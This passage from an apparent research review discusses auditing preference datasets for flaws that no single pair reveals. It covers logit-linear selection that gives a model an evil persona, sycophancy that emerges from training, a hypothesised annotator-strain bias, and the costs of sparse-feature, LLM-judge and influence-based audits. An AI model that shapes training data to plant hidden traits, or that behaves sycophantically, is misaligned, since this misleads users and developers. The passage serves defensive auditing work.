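### Flaws that no single pair shows

Even a good reader can't see some flaws in any single pair. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier method, logit-linear selection, that picks pairs from an existing preference dataset according to their correlation with a trait. The effects of the individual pairs add up, and training on the selection can give a model a favourite animal or an evil persona. Similarly, Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy in Dolci seemed to come from small differences across ordinary pairs.

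Changes in the annotators over time could produce another flaw of this kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label under sustained strain may begin to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. Let p₀ be the usual chance that an annotator picks the comforting response, f the share of labels from strained annotators and δ the change in their chance of picking it. The average chance across the dataset is then

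p₀ + fδ.

If a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split between two responses becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting one. A reward model that fits these labels scores the comforting response about 0.12 higher. Training a policy on this reward with β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of that response by exp(0.12/0.2), or about 1.8. The labels may all look correct, since a reasonable person could have chosen either response.

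This is a hypothesis, and the paper presents no preference data to support it. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, which expose people to more disturbing material than preference ranking usually does. Agreement between annotators would not rule out the problem, because people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group correlate at 0.1, the annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

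An auditor looking for this bias needs to know when each label was made and preferably who made it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether preferences drift within a session, and whether many annotators shift at the same time. The drift has to remain after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the models that wrote the responses. Preference datasets often have timestamps, but annotator IDs are less reliable. Internals can't replace this information, but they could help describe the drift. For example, an auditor could test whether the weight annotators give to a WIMHF feature, such as emotional support, changes between the start and end of a session. A language model's ratings of the same property might work equally well.

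### Cost, discovery and tracing

The cheapest method depends on what the auditor already has. Goodfire's probe was cheapest only because the researchers already had prompts that showed the behaviour. For open-ended searches, dataset size matters more. WIMHF tests five descriptions of each of its 32 features on 300 pairs, which takes 48,000 language-model judgements regardless of the dataset's size. ICAI tests every candidate principle on every pair. With 100 principles and Dolci's 260,000 pairs, that would take 26 million judgements, though one prompt can cover several principles and the auditor can test a sample of the pairs.

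The Diplomacy results suggest that an auditor without a hypothesis has good reason to use both approaches. Sparse features are better for finding small differences that recur across thousands of pairs. A language model is better at judging whether a response suits its prompt, which WIMHF's features can't show. If the budget covers only one, using a strong language model to read a few hundred pairs is probably the better start, because it needs no training and its mistakes are easy to check.

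The case for using internals is strongest when the task is to trace a behaviour to particular examples. A reader can list the pairs that display a trait, but the model may have learned the trait from pairs that don't display it. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment with bad advice, filtering by influence changed the model at least as much as filtering with a text classifier, even though the classifier was better at recognising the bad examples. However, an LLM judge did best in Rosser and Lee's test with planted financial advice, where the harmful examples were easy to recognise.

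Influence scores only narrowly beat GPT-4o at finding planted length flips, and a newer language model might well close that gap. A newer model would help less with tracing, because a pair's text doesn't show what the model being trained has already learned.
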